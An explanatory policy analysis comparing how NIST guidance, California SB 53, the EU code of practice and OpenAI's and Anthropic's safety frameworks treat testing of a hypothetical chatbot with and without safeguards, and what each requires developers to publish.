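The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. The draft advises but does not require developers to measure how much a model could help someone cause serious harm, and to check whether attackers could get around its safeguards. A developer that followed this advice would want test results with the safeguards on and with them off.

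California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, before deploying a new model, a summary of their risk assessment. The law doesn't prescribe whether safeguards should be on or off in the tests used for that summary. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

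SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company's promise about test conditions can become a legal duty, depending on which document contains it. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the California and EU rules, and says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law. If the instruction to test a model that rarely refuses appears only in the Preparedness Framework, California may have trouble enforcing it.

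### Four questions for each text

| Text | Must the developer test the unprotected system? | Must it test the protected system? | Must it publish both results? | Who gets the version without safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (voluntary, with legal duties behind it) | Implied by the elicitation rules, but they don't name the safeguards to remove | Yes | No; a summary at most | Independent evaluators after release, with exceptions; they get the least protected version available |
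| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Yes, with refusals almost eliminated | Yes, for models at High or above | Partly; OpenAI may summarize or redact | Nobody has a right to it |
| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Not stated; version 2.2 required it | It must discuss how well safeguards work, but the policy prescribes no test | Partly; a public report covers both subjects, with redactions | Not stated; outside reviewers get the report |
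| NIST draft guidance | No; voluntary | No; voluntary | No; voluntary | No right of access |
| California SB 53 | Not stated | Not stated | No; a summary of the risk assessment | Not stated |

### Applying the texts to the imagined chatbot

None of the five texts sets a maximum failure rate, so neither 10% nor 0.2% is a pass or a fail in itself. The developer first has to find out what the dangerous answers contain. They may only repeat a chemistry textbook, in which case the model might fall below every danger threshold even at a 60% failure rate, or experts may judge them good enough to help a novice make a chemical weapon.

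Under OpenAI's framework, the developer would use the helpful-only version to assess capability and would probably rate the chatbot High, which would bar its release without adequate safeguards. The 0.2% would go into the Safeguards Report as evidence for the filter, along with results from people trying to defeat it. The developer would then have to judge whether the remaining risk was small enough. The 10% would help measure what the filter adds to the learned refusals, but it wouldn't determine the capability level or the release decision.

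A signatory to the EU code would need to run similar tests and report the results to the AI Office. After release, it would also have to give independent evaluators the helpful-only version, unless an exemption applied. The evaluators could then find the 60% rate themselves, so the code has the strongest access requirement of the five texts. That requirement would be much weaker if the developer had never built a helpful-only version, because the evaluators might then get only the model that gives dangerous answers 10% of the time.

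Under Anthropic's policy, the developer would discuss the chatbot's capabilities, its filter and the remaining risk in a Risk Report. A careful developer would include the helpful-only result because the report has to address theft of the model. But a developer that tested the chatbot only with its refusals in place could argue that it had followed the policy, and readers of a redacted report might not know which version was tested.

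If the developer then decided that a 0.2% failure rate was too high, Anthropic's current policy wouldn't necessarily stop the release. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. The current one requires a delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, though the company says it can still pause at other times.

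In California, if the developer had followed its own framework, it could publish a truthful summary that described the remaining risk as low and gave neither percentage. If that framework called for testing only the finished product, the 0.2% might be the only rate the developer measured. The NIST draft would encourage further testing but couldn't require it.

The developer might later want to loosen the filter because it blocks too many legitimate chemistry questions. Under Anthropic's policy, it would have to record any noteworthy change, usually in the next Risk Report, and try hard to ensure that a lasting change didn't significantly increase the risk. Under the EU code, it would have to keep assessing whether its safeguards worked. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall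 risk doesn't rise. To use that exception responsibly, the developer would need to know how dangerous its chatbot was with the filter loosened, which neither the 10% nor the 0.2% figure measures.
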